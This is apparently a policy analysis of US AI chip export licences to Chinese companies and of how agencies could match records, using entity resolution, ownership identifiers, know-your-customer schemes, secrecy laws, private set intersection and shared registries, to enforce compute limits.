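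If officials meant to allow 75,000 chips per supplier, Tencent's two approvals broke no limit and aren't duplicates. Outsiders can't tell whether they meant this, because the limit isn't in the main published conditions of the January rule, which cap China's total. It is known only from unnamed sources, who don't all agree. James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which matches neither the 75,000 in the earlier reports nor the 150,000 that BIS approved for Tencent.

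A limit for each supplier is the easiest to enforce. Buyers could order H200s directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo told Reuters that it was approved to sell them "as part of Nvidia's export license". Nvidia can therefore add Lenovo's sales to its own, but it cannot see AMD's.

Counting in chips also favours the supplier with the more powerful chip. An MI325X has about a third more TPP than an H200, so Tencent's 150,000 approved chips are equivalent to about 174,000 H200s.

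### Requests that may be duplicates, and a possible total limit

The 3.4 million chips that companies requested may include some orders more than once. Sellers may have applied repeatedly for the same order, through different distributors or after a first application stalled. If so, adding up applications would overstate Chinese demand, just as adding up connection requests overstates the demand for power. Alibaba's share alone, 950,000 chips, exceeds the total that BIS approved for all of China. Alibaba may really have wanted that many. In March, The Business Times reported that a limit of 75,000 was less than half of what Alibaba had privately told Nvidia it wanted, which is consistent with any figure above 150,000.

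The approvals were also nearing another reported limit. The people who described the per-customer cap in March said total shipments to China could reach one million units, an upper bound that Donald Trump's team had set earlier. By the end of May, BIS's approvals had left room for about 120,000 more chips, enough for only one more customer at 75,000.

Forkast, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-July officials had also cleared ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra to buy H200s, and Zhuhai Hengqin, a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft, to buy AMD's chips. It gave no quantities, but at 75,000 chips each, these three approvals would have brought the total to about 1.1 million. The bound may have lapsed by then, or the new approvals may have been small. Either way, an official deciding the ZTE case would have needed to know about the Kingsoft case, and a total based on shipments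 would not have helped.

### Tencent and the Pentagon's list

The Defense Department keeps a public list of what it calls Chinese military companies, under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Being on the list mainly affects a company's chances of doing business with the Pentagon. BIS restricts licences through its own Entity List and its rules on military users, so it can lawfully license chips for a company on the Pentagon's list. But when one department names a company as a military threat and another lets it buy 150,000 AI chips, the decisions at least appear to conflict.

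The four companies on the current list that got approvals are Tencent, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Baidu was approved for 43,000 chips and BYD for 4,000, according to Goel in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Together, the four account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire described a share of that size as "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review.

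The dates weaken part of that criticism. Only Tencent, with 17 per cent of the chips, was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS decided each case. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, almost a year before the first approvals in these records, and added the other three only in June 2026. But officials can't have been surprised by the June list, because Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon had briefly added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February before withdrawing that version.

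Poor data-sharing probably doesn't explain Tencent's approval. The list is public, and one of Tencent's two approvals was in its own name, though officials might have missed the other, for Orient Power Holdings. The Defense Department also reviews export licences. Nvidia said that several agencies took part in the process, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and under the January rule, BIS and "reviewing agencies" would decide these cases. BIS doesn't appear to have said publicly which agencies reviewed Tencent's application or what they recommended.

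The Defense Department's recommendation would show much more clearly what happened. If the department opposed the licence and lost, the two departments had different policies and the appeals process determined which prevailed. If it supported the licence, it didn't think that being on its own list should stop a company from buying H200s. It may also have missed its deadline, which counts as having no objection. Only the missed deadline would be an administrative failure that better systems might prevent.

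The public evidence suggests a difference in policy. The January rule bars sales to military users, so BIS must have concluded that Tencent wasn't one for export control purposes. Meeks complained in July that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The Pentagon added Chinese companies to its own list during that time. Commerce responded to the November disclosure by saying that its H200 licensing followed the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. That explains which test BIS applied, but not why it gave the Pentagon's list so little weight.

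Approvals for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD from the spring of 2026 could remain valid until 2030, and the June listing did not cancel them. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence, but someone first has to compare the outstanding licences with each new version of the list. For these three companies, that comparison would have covered 122,000 approved chips.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block an individual export licence by joint resolution before the licence takes effect, according to Forkast. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–2 in January, and a Senate committee later added it to its version of the annual defence bill. The Act would add another body that could disagree with BIS, but any disagreement would come before chips shipped.

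### How many of the approved chips shipped

In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses" for H200s and equivalent chips, the South China Morning Post reported. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by then.

Sales later picked up. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of what BIS had approved by May. Nvidia then stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those BIS had licensed.

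Neither Tencent nor ByteDance is therefore likely to have received even 75,000 chips. So far, any duplicate authorisations exist only on paper. They still matter because Nvidia itself stopped the shipments and could resume them while the licences remain valid.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how one part of a government can suspect a buyer while others may not know. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about the case, saying that they don't normally comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate press reports. Lawmakers had been pressing Kessler on whether Nvidia had intervened in a smuggling investigation that Eastland and Ford do not name.

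The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the statement, gives the departments' account:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into possible export-control violations, after its own monitoring had turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.
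- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. It said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

The departments reply that they found the problem themselves and pursued it. The timeline supports that, but it doesn't show whether the case moved quickly enough, since Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and didn't ask for Nvidia's records until May 2025.

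Investigators had to ask Nvidia how many chips Megaspeed had received, which suggests that BIS could not find out from government records. Sales to a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence at the time, so BIS would have had no licence file for them, and customs filings might have named only a distributor. The November 2026 rule's licence requirement for Singapore would fill part of this gap.

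Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, so it has the same weakness as a limit that each supplier counts alone. The joint statement doesn't mention the Entity List, which every exporter can check. If BIS hasn't listed Megaspeed there, a reseller of AMD chips or second-hand Nvidia servers could check every public list and find nothing. Investigators have good reason to keep quiet, since a public listing alerts the suspect. But until they act, an office outside the investigation could license, fund or supply the company in good faith.

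Criminal cases make this harder because American law restricts what prosecutors can share from a grand jury, which hears evidence in secret before serious federal charges. Licensing officials may therefore learn less about a suspect once the Justice Department takes over. A warning to "ask before approving", with no reason given, would still let a licensing officer pause an application.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia's applications for China included requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales. In its announcement, the committee doesn't name these possible fronts or say whether BIS approved the requests. BIS has both licensing and enforcement staff, so it could have checked each proposed intermediary against its own investigations without asking another department. Neither the committee nor BIS has said whether BIS did this.

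## Matching one applicant's records across agencies

BIS can't check a buyer against its own investigations, and ERCOT can't list a parent company's requests, until someone decides which records concern the same company. The example below uses an invented American AI developer called Halden and assumes that each office has accurately recorded its dealings with the company.

| Office | Name on the record | What the record describes | Quantity | Date |
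|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (monthly report) | Halden Cloud Malaysia | A shipment | 5,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| A Texas utility | HLD Abilene 2 | A site | 300 megawatts | Requested in March 2026, for power in 2029 |
| European Commission | Halden Ireland | A model | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | December 2026, for a run of 100 days |
| New York's DIGIT | Halden, Inc. | A company | None | December 2026 |

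If Halden's engineers also helped a university team with a EuroHPC award, the record of that award would list a professor and a project, with the compute measured in chip-hours.

These figures can't meaningfully be added together, but an official can check whether they are consistent. At 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, 5,000 H200s would need about 880 days for the training run that Halden has described to the Commission. Finishing in 100 days would take about 44,000. The Texas site has no power until 2029, so Halden must have at least 39,000 more chips somewhere that none of the four records mentions. But an official could work this out only after learning that Halden Ireland and Halden Cloud Malaysia have the same owner.

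### Converting one unit into another

| From | To | Calculation | What the official must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | TPP | Chips × TPP per chip | The exact chip model |
| Megawatts | Chips | Power ÷ power per chip, with cooling | The chip model, and that little else runs on the site |
| Chip-hours | FLOP | Hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation | The chip model and the share of peak speed reached |
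| FLOP | Chips | FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak speed × utilisation) | All of that, plus the length of the run |
| Approved chips | Installed chips | Approvals minus undelivered chips | That someone reports deliveries |

The chip model matters more every year. A 300-megawatt site full of H100s, at 1,400 watts each, holds about 214,000 chips with a combined TPP of 3.4 billion. National Law Review estimates the TPP of Nvidia's newer B200 at 36,000, and an eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. With the same allowance for cooling, the site would hold about 153,000 B200s with a combined TPP of 5.5 billion. An official who assumed B200s at a site full of H100s would overestimate its combined TPP by about 60 per cent.

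Utilisation causes a bigger error. An H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak speed and 1.4 × 10^18 at 40 per cent of peak. A cloud customer would therefore pass 10^26 FLOP after 28 million chip-hours at peak speed, or 70 million at 40 per cent. A provider that always assumes peak speed will flag some customers too early, which is the safer mistake if the aim is to spot large training runs.

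The simplest rule for comparing dates, which can't be matched with a formula, is to choose one day and work out what each record implies was in place then. On 31 December 2026, for example, Halden would have up to 5,000 H200s in Malaysia, no power in Texas and a model partway through training.

### Company numbers, LEIs, site numbers and serial numbers

Registration numbers can usually show whether differently spelled names refer to the same company. Every Chinese company has an 18-character code, so if the code appeared on both of DiDi's chip approvals, an official could tell whether "Beijing DiDi" and "Beijing Didi Infinity Technology and Development" are one company. But a subsidiary has its own number, which doesn't identify its owner, and numbers from different countries' registers are not linked. The United States has no national company register, but the federal government gives a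 Unique Entity Identifier to organisations that register for its contracts and grants. A university with an NSF award will therefore have one, though a Chinese chip buyer normally won't.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character company code that works across borders. Financial regulators created it after the 2008 crisis, when they had struggled to work out which companies belonged to a failing bank. A company's entry in the public LEI database can name its direct and ultimate parents, which is close to what BIS needs. But the LEI system counts a company as a parent only if it includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts, so an investor with a large minority stake may not appear. A company can also give a reason instead of naming a parent, such as being controlled by a private individual. Many companies that don't trade securities or derivatives have no LEI, and companies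 that have one must renew it every year.

Site numbers help match records filed under different company names. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality gives each site it regulates one number and each permit holder another. If ERCOT asked developers for both, it could match a power request from HLD Abilene 2 with an air permit in a contractor's name. But a site number doesn't show who rents the machines inside. It also can't reveal duplicate power requests on its own, because a developer seeking power for one data centre in four places has four real sites.

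Serial numbers, which BIS's monthly reports lack, identify the hardware itself and would reveal when two operators were claiming the same chip. But a listed serial number doesn't prove that the chip is still in the building. Operators also replace failed chips, so even an accurate list goes out of date unless somebody updates it.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Many records have no identifier in common, so officials have to judge from names, addresses and countries whether they belong to the same applicant. Methods for doing this are called record linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard method in 1969. For each field, it uses m, the chance that the field agrees if the two records really match, and u, the chance that it agrees if they don't. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from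 Britain's Ministry of Justice, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence.

Suppose a BIS officer wants to know whether the company on a licence application is the same as one entry in a list of 10,000 data centre operators. These values are invented for illustration:

| Field | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Address | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
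| Country | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| Ultimate parent's identifier | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 9,800 |

The officer expects one real match on the list, so the odds that any particular entry is the right one start at about 1 to 10,000. Name, address and country all agree. The officer multiplies the starting odds by the three ratios:

1/10,000 × 90 × 16 × 4.75 = 0.684

Odds of 0.684 to 1 mean a probability of 0.684 ÷ 1.684, or about 0.41, that the two records concern the same company. They are more likely to concern different companies, even though all three fields agree. The chance that a wrong entry agrees on all three fields is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000, so a list of 10,000 will contain about one wrong entry that does. The right entry agrees on all three only 68 per cent of the time, because names have typos and companies move.

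If the ultimate parent's identifier also agrees, the odds become 0.684 × 9,800, or about 6,700 to 1, and the probability rises above 0.999. Splink adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. On that scale, the identifier adds 13.3 to the score, more than the 12.7 from the other three fields combined.

The method assumes that the fields are independent, but country and address aren't, since two records with the same address must have the same country. Agreement on country therefore adds no evidence here, and without it the probability falls from 0.41 to 0.13. A shared address can also be weak evidence. Hundreds of thousands of companies have used a single office building in Wilmington, Delaware, as their registered address, and for them u is far higher than 0.05.

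The starting odds matter just as much. If the officer already knew that the buyer was one of 100 licensed operators, the same agreement on name, address and country would give a match probability of 0.99, or 0.94 if country were left out.

An official also has to decide whether a match means the same company or the same owner. Suppose two records agree on country and parent but have different names and addresses, as two subsidiaries would. A field that disagrees multiplies the odds of a match by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is about 0.10 for the name and 0.21 for the address. The probability that the records belong to the same company comes out at 0.09, which is reasonable because they probably belong to two. But an official adding up a group's chips needs to know whether the records share an owner, and should group them by parent identifier before calculating match probabilities.

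The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the ministry applies the method to people's prison, probation and court records. Two records get the same identifier if their match probability exceeds a set threshold. Fellegi and Sunter also allowed for a middle group of pairs for a person to review. This would suit chip licences well, because BIS expected few enough applications under its January rule for staff to check every doubtful case.

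### Error rates in company matching

Published tests measure precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of real matches that the method finds. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) reports that traditional methods that compare spellings classified pairs of Portuguese company names with more than 92 per cent accuracy, despite abbreviations and misspellings. But the paper warns that even a few false matches are too many in legal and financial work, and notes that many countries have no open company register from which to build such a test.

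Small changes to a company's name can cause matching software to miss it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) matched employers to a commercial database run by Revelio, a labour-data company. On a sample of 100, an AI agent had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.99. The paper also tested Revelio's own algorithm on 995 firms whose correct match was known, after adding endings such as "Ltd." or "GmbH" to their names. The algorithm's recall was 0.76, and it returned no match for 22.7 per cent of the altered names. In most of its mistakes, the AI agent matched a subsidiary to its parent, which would do no harm in a group total but could put a licence in the wrong company's file.

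Finding a company's owner is much harder than recognising its name. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested five matching methods on a year of US federal contract records, in which suppliers report their own ultimate parents. Gupta divided the real links between subsidiaries and parents into three groups by how similar the names were.

| Names of subsidiary and parent | Share of real links | Links the best method found |
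|---|---|---|
| Identical after tidying | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% |

Weighted by those shares, the best method finds about two-thirds of all links. Most of the failures in the last group happen before any matching. Software can't compare every record with every other, so it first selects likely pairs, and the seven selection methods Gupta tried together missed 93 per cent of these links. A better matching model would never receive those pairs. Gupta found 64 per cent of the links between such different names in lists of subsidiaries that parent companies had filed with the US securities regulator, which suggests that most are not errors in the data. When he repeated the check with the wrong parents, the figure was 0.16 per cent.

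Among the chip approvals that Congress published, DiDi's two are under names that share a distinctive word, so software would have perhaps an even chance of linking them. An official has to know already or look up that "Beijing Zitiao Network Technology" is linked to ByteDance and "Orient Power Holdings" to Tencent, because nothing in the names suggests it.

Official sources can disagree about who a company's parent is. Gupta compared two official channels that publish the same federal registration data. For 248 suppliers, both channels listed a parent other than the supplier itself, but they gave the same parent identifier in only 64.9 per cent of cases. In 18.5 per cent they listed a substantively different company. Some of these differences were errors, and others arose because a company had changed hands and only one channel showed the new owner. A usable register would therefore need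 a start and end date for each parent, so that an official could find who owned a buyer on the day it got its licence.

An unreliable parent identifier is still useful. If m were 0.65 instead of 0.98, the m/u ratio in the worked example would fall from 9,800 to 6,500, and a record that agreed on all four fields would still have a probability above 0.999. However, the identifier would miss about a third of the real matches, because their records would show different parents.

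False links cause a different problem because they spread. If software links record A to B and B to C, it normally treats all three as one company. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which tested matching methods on six datasets, found that a single wrong link could merge unrelated groups of records. If software wrongly treats a Singapore distributor and one of its customers as the same company, every other buyer linked to that distributor joins the group, and an official applying a limit per group might refuse them all. In those tests, comparing sample records from both groups again before each merge gave the best results on four of the six datasets.

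### Identity checks on cloud customers

Government records often contain no owner at all, so officials need another source. Cloud providers are an obvious one, because they know who pays them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make them check large customers much as banks do. Under their scheme a provider would have to:

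- collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and a unique identifier such as a tax number
- identify everyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it, with their date of birth, nationality and government identity number
- check these details against government registers at home and abroad
- report customers that fit a high-risk profile, and keep records of large rentals that it granted or refused

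The checks in Egan and Heim's scheme would start at a threshold in total operations, which a provider can estimate from the chip-hours it already bills. BIS's November rule uses a capacity threshold instead. The scheme wouldn't need access to a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim expected it to affect few customers, since only a handful of models were large enough in 2023.

A customer could stay under a threshold applied to each provider by splitting its work. Someone who needs 80 million H100 hours could rent 40 million from each of two providers. At 40 per cent of peak performance, each provider would see about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, under a 10^26 threshold, while the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Bank customers have similarly broken up cash payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to share information about customers who split their work, but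 acknowledged that antitrust law might stop competitors from doing so and called for government guidance.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department took up part of the idea by proposing that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal stems from an earlier executive order, E.O. 13984, according to the text on Justia (2024). Providers would also have had to verify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

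BIS instead made customer checks law through its chip export rules of January and November 2026. According to National Law Review, the November rule doesn't by its terms cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. Egan and Heim, however, had mainly American providers in mind. An operator in Johor may therefore have to find out who owns its Chinese customer, while the rule doesn't require this of an operator in Virginia that rents the same chips to the same company.

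The ownership data will also be uneven, because each scheme defines reportable ownership differently. New York asks large private developers to list owners of 5 per cent or more, while Egan and Heim's scheme uses 25 per cent. An investor with 10 per cent of Halden would appear in New York's file but not in a provider's file under Egan and Heim's scheme. The November rule covers direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country, so two data centres could reasonably record different answers about the same customer. If BIS also required them to record each customer's LEI or registration number, it could at least tell that both answers concerned the same company.

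Providers would need something to check these answers against. Egan and Heim mentioned a new Treasury rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report who controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which removed most of the records. Egan and Heim also described how American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and filings rose sharply. BIS can probably expect data centres to neglect their reporting duties too until it penalises one.

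### Secrecy laws

Matching records across agencies helps only if the law lets the agencies compare files. The main American text is the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, which contains part of the Export Control Reform Act. It requires BIS to withhold licence applications, licences and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. The Secretary could use this exception to publish the total number of chips approved for each country, or a running count against the cap on H200s, without naming buyers.

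The rules for sharing within government are looser. Federal agencies that enforce export controls must share licensing and enforcement information with each other when it helps enforcement, provided they can protect their sources and methods. Other federal agencies may receive it case by case. If the NSF asked whether BIS had refused a licence to an applicant for computing time, BIS could answer but wouldn't have to. The provision for case-by-case sharing is headed "Information sharing with Federal agencies", so it doesn't obviously cover a state office such as New York's DIGIT or a private non-profit corporation such as ERCOT.

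The duty to share excludes confidential census data, and tax returns have their own, stricter disclosure law. This limits matching because corporate groups that file a joint federal tax return must list their subsidiaries. The Internal Revenue Service therefore has one of the better lists of who owns whom in America, but a licensing officer can't simply consult it.

GAO could probably compare more of these files than anyone else. The act doesn't let BIS withhold licence information from GAO, whose staff may pass confidential details only to Congress. GAO auditors could therefore match BIS's licences against other federal records and publish the number of matches without names. Congress also gets reports that name the end users of some licences, but another section of the U.S. Code lets the public see only the aggregate statistics.

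The regulation in eCFR's *Disclosure of information* protects applications for weapons licences in much the same way as those for chips, with the Secretary of State deciding on releases. But the underlying law makes the destination countries, and the types and quantities of arms licensed, public by default. If the same default had applied to chips, people could have learned how many H200s BIS had approved for China without waiting for a congressional committee to publish the files.

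EU law has no single equivalent. The EU's main treaty binds its officials to professional secrecy, especially about companies and their business relations. The AI Act also requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential what they learn while applying it. An AI Office official who wanted to send a training notice to an electricity regulator would probably have to show that doing so served the act's purposes.

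Data protection law also limits ownership records, because it protects people's details, such as an owner's name and date of birth, though generally not a company's number and address. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened national registers of beneficial owners to the general public, though public authorities kept their access. A chip exporter may now have to prove a legitimate interest before it can look up who owns a European data centre's customers.

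### Comparing lists without showing them

Agencies can sometimes use private set intersection to find the entries they have in common without exchanging their lists. This only works if both agencies use the same identifiers.

Agencies can't protect their identifiers by scrambling them with a public formula, called a hash, and comparing the results. The LEI database is public and has a few million entries, so anyone who received the scrambled list could run every LEI through the same formula and recover the originals.

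Private set intersection adds a secret number on each side. Suppose that ERCOT and PJM want to know which parent companies have requests with both of them:

1. Each operator turns every LEI on its list into a number with the same hash.
2. ERCOT raises each of its numbers to a secret power that only it knows, and PJM does the same with a different power. Each keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number.
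3. They swap the results. ERCOT raises PJM's numbers to ERCOT's power, and PJM raises ERCOT's numbers to PJM's power and returns them in the same order.
4. Every number now carries both powers. ERCOT looks for values that appear in both sets and, because it knows the order of its own list, can tell which of its applicants they belong to.

For example, suppose an LEI hashes to 3, the prime is 23, and the secret powers are 5 for ERCOT and 7 for PJM. ERCOT calculates 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. PJM then calculates 13^7, which leaves 9. If the same LEI is on PJM's list, PJM calculates 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves 2, and ERCOT then calculates 2^5 = 32, which also leaves 9. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, so the same company always ends up with the same value. With primes hundreds of digits long, neither side can feasibly work back from the other's numbers.

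ERCOT would learn which of its applicants also had requests with PJM and how long PJM's list was, but not who else was on it. It would still have to ask the developers which of those requests were spare.

Both operators have to enter their lists honestly. If PJM let ERCOT submit every LEI in the world, ERCOT would learn PJM's whole list. The identifiers must also show any tie between two companies before the comparison starts. If one office enters a subsidiary's LEI and the other enters its parent's, the software will find no match. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (Adir, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that tolerates differences in spelling and address. It compared two lists of about a million records each in 11 to 45 minutes, depending on the network, so speed wouldn't be a problem for a few thousand applicants.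 But tolerating spelling differences wouldn't help link Tencent with Orient Power Holdings.

Researchers have improved these methods faster than government agencies have adopted them. In *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector*, Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025) worked with a government body that links citizens' tax and health records for research. Currently, agencies send this body their data with identifiers included, and it links the records before removing the identifiers, so it sees far more than the researchers ever will. Under the new design, it would receive only pseudonymised records of people who appear in every agency's list, and the agencies would learn nothing about each other's data. Verslype and colleagues built and tested the design, but they describe the older method as the one in use.

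In a 2015 government project, Estonian researchers used a related technique to link about ten million tax records with education records while both stayed encrypted. They were studying whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate. The overview *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2022) also reports that national security agencies and crime investigators use such methods to identify people who have committed fraud or other crimes.

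For compute, the technique is most useful when both lists are secret. It would help two utilities that can't show each other their customers, or BIS and Malaysia's trade ministry if they wanted to compare the data centres in their records. BIS doesn't need it to check licence holders against NSF awards or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, because it can search those public lists itself. Secrecy laws would still apply. If a match showed Malaysia that a company had a BIS licence file, BIS would be disclosing licensing information and would need legal authority to do so.

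## Ways to join agencies' records, and how they have worked in other fields

Once two offices have matched their records on a company, someone has to decide where to keep that information and who must check it before granting anything. Governments have used five broad designs for this in other fields. The loosest is a list that anyone can search, and the tightest is a single register that every transfer must go through.

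Only some of the designs can enforce a limit. Suppose a buyer is allowed 75,000 chips in total and orders 50,000 from each of two sellers. Unless the system reserves part of the limit for the first order before checking the second, both could go through.

| Design | Who writes | Who reads | Who corrects errors | Can it set an amount aside before a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common published list | Each agency, for its own entries | Anyone | The agency that made the entry | No |
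| Yes-or-no query | Each agency, in its own database | Approved users, who see only the answer | The agency whose database supplied the answer | Only if a "yes" also places a hold |
| Index over separate databases | Each agency, with software copying a few fields | Officials at the agencies that take part | The agency with the full record | Only if agencies enter pending cases and must check them |
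| One shared database | Several regulators, often using reports from companies | Those regulators, and companies for their own entries | The regulator responsible for the company | Yes, if pending cases count towards the limit |
| One central registry | One operator, with account holders ordering transfers | The operator, and others as the law allows | The operator | Yes |

### A common published list

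The US Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury publish lists of companies and people that exporters must avoid or treat with caution. In November 2014, the Department of Commerce's *New Search Tool Driven by API Helps U.S. Companies Comply* announced a way to search nine of these lists at once. The Consolidated Screening List, which combines them, now covers eleven, according to *Consolidated Screening List API*, an entry in the government's data catalogue.

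The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines lists that departments still write themselves. Software copies them in at 5 a.m. every day, but the combined list goes out of date if a department doesn't supply an updated file. The agency tells exporters to check the Federal Register and the departments' own lists before they act on a match. Exporters can search by approximate spelling, which helps with names translated from Chinese or Russian, and each result has a score for how closely it matches.

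The tool combines the names but not the rules attached to them. If a company is on the Denied Persons List, an exporter may not make a sale that would breach the company's denial order. A listing on the Unverified List is only a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before the sale.

A combined list also has the gaps of its source lists. GAO's 1994 report *Export Controls* found that State and Commerce had left many relevant companies and individuals off their watchlists, and had licensed some parties without considering the information available against them. Today's combined list omits the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, a gap that matters for AI chips. An exporter that looked up Tencent wouldn't learn that the Pentagon had named it.

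This design would work for compute with almost no changes if the information is already public. The NSF and EuroHPC could feed their lists of computing awards into one search page, and the Pentagon could add its list to the existing tool. But a public list can't include confidential licences or companies under secret investigation. It also can't help the two sellers with orders for 50,000 chips, since both would find that the buyer isn't restricted and go ahead.

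### A yes-or-no query

Sellers of radioactive material need to know whether a buyer's licence is genuine and how much material it allows, but they don't need to see the buyer's whole file. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses some users of this material, such as hospitals and industrial companies. In 39 states, called Agreement States, the state has taken over this job. There are more than 18,000 licences in total, of which the NRC oversees about 2,000, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025). A supplier in Texas that sells to a hospital in Ohio therefore relies on a licence from another state's regulator.

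In response, the NRC opened a query service in May 2013. The NRC's *License Verification System (LVS)* explains that the service draws on two databases, one of licences and one of the radioactive sources that licensees hold. An approved seller can use it to confirm that a buyer's licence is valid and that the buyer may acquire the type and quantity it wants. With both databases, the service can presumably take account of what the buyer already has. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of National Source Tracking System Information System Development* (2008) gave 2010 to 2011 as the planned date for the query service and the licence database, so both came late.

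The two databases help only with what they contain, and the NRC tracks only the two most dangerous of the five categories into which the International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources. GAO auditors have found weaknesses in how sellers check licences for the third category and have asked the NRC to track those sources too, but the Commission declined. The NRC pointed out in its reply to GAO, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*, that its rules already require sellers to verify a buyer's licence. It also cited a task force of 14 federal agencies and one state organisation, which had concluded that current measures were adequate. The disagreement is partly about whether more records would be worth the cost, and a compute registry with any minimum size for entries would raise the same question.

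For compute, a query would help companies that now cannot check a licence. A freight forwarder, bank or reseller could enter the buyer's identifier, the chip model and the quantity, and get an answer without seeing the licence file. BIS would need legal authority even to confirm a licence.

It would also have to limit repeated questions. A competitor could ask whether a buyer's licence covers 64,000 chips, then 32,000 or 96,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seventeen answers are enough to identify any figure up to 131,072 (2^17). BIS could tie each question to a named order and log it, which would make such probing easy to spot.

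A query also doesn't reserve anything, so both sellers could ask on the same day whether the buyer may have 50,000 chips, and both would get a "yes". To prevent this, the service would have to place an expiring hold on 50,000 chips when it answered the first seller.

### An index over separate databases

An index might record only a company's identifier, the type of record, its date and the office that holds it. An official who found an entry would have to ask that office for the full record.

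BIS and the departments that review its licences could use an index. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that few people at the Defense and Energy departments have access to the classified website where BIS keeps its reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are. BIS also doesn't put the reports in USXPORTS, the system those departments use to review licence applications. Energy Department officials told GAO that they therefore don't always know a report exists and may not think to look for it. An index entry could alert them without BIS having to move the report.

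Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes worked around this by recommending denial only to trigger the formal dispute process, in which all the departments get more information. So even if BIS published the Defense Department's recommendation on Tencent's chips, an objection might mean only that the reviewers wanted more information.

The NRC has linked its licence and source-tracking databases in a way that a compute index could copy. Under the NRC's *Web-Based Licensing (WBL)/National Source Tracking System (NSTS) License Synchronization Overview and Process*, the licence database is the authority on every licence. Software copies changes in one direction, from the licence database to the tracking database, at 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. If the records for a licence differ, the licence database's version replaces the other. Companies can't edit the copied fields, so they have to ask their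 regulator to correct them.

The link also blocks some mistakes. A regulator who tries to mark a licence as retired or revoked gets an error message if the tracking database still shows radioactive sources under it. If BIS linked its licence files to its monthly shipment reports, a similar check could stop staff from closing a data centre's file while thousands of chips were still registered there.

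Because records are copied only three times a day, a change that a regulator makes to a licence at 7 p.m. won't reach the tracking database until 10 the next morning. The delay would matter little for chip shipments, which take days, but a cloud customer could rent a cluster and finish with it overnight.

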